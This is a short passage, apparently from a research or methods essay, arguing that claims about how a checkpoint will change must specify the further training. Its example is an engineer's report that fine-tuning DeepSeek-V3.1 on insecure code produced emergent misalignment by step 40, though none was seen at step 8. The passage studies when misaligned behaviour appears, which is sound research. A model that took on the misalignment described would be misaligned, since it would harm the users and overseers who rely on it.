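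A claim about how a checkpoint will change has to specify the further training, because identical checkpoints can change differently depending on how they are trained next. An engineer could report on the DeepSeek-V3.1 run as follows: "At step 8 of fine-tuning on insecure code, the model showed no emergent misalignment on our alignment tests. In this run, emergent misalignment appeared before step 40 on the same data. We don't know whether it would have appeared on different data." An engineer who has only reached step 8 can't observe what happens later, and has to predict it from earlier runs with similar models and data. The case for continuing then depends partly on how similar those runs were.
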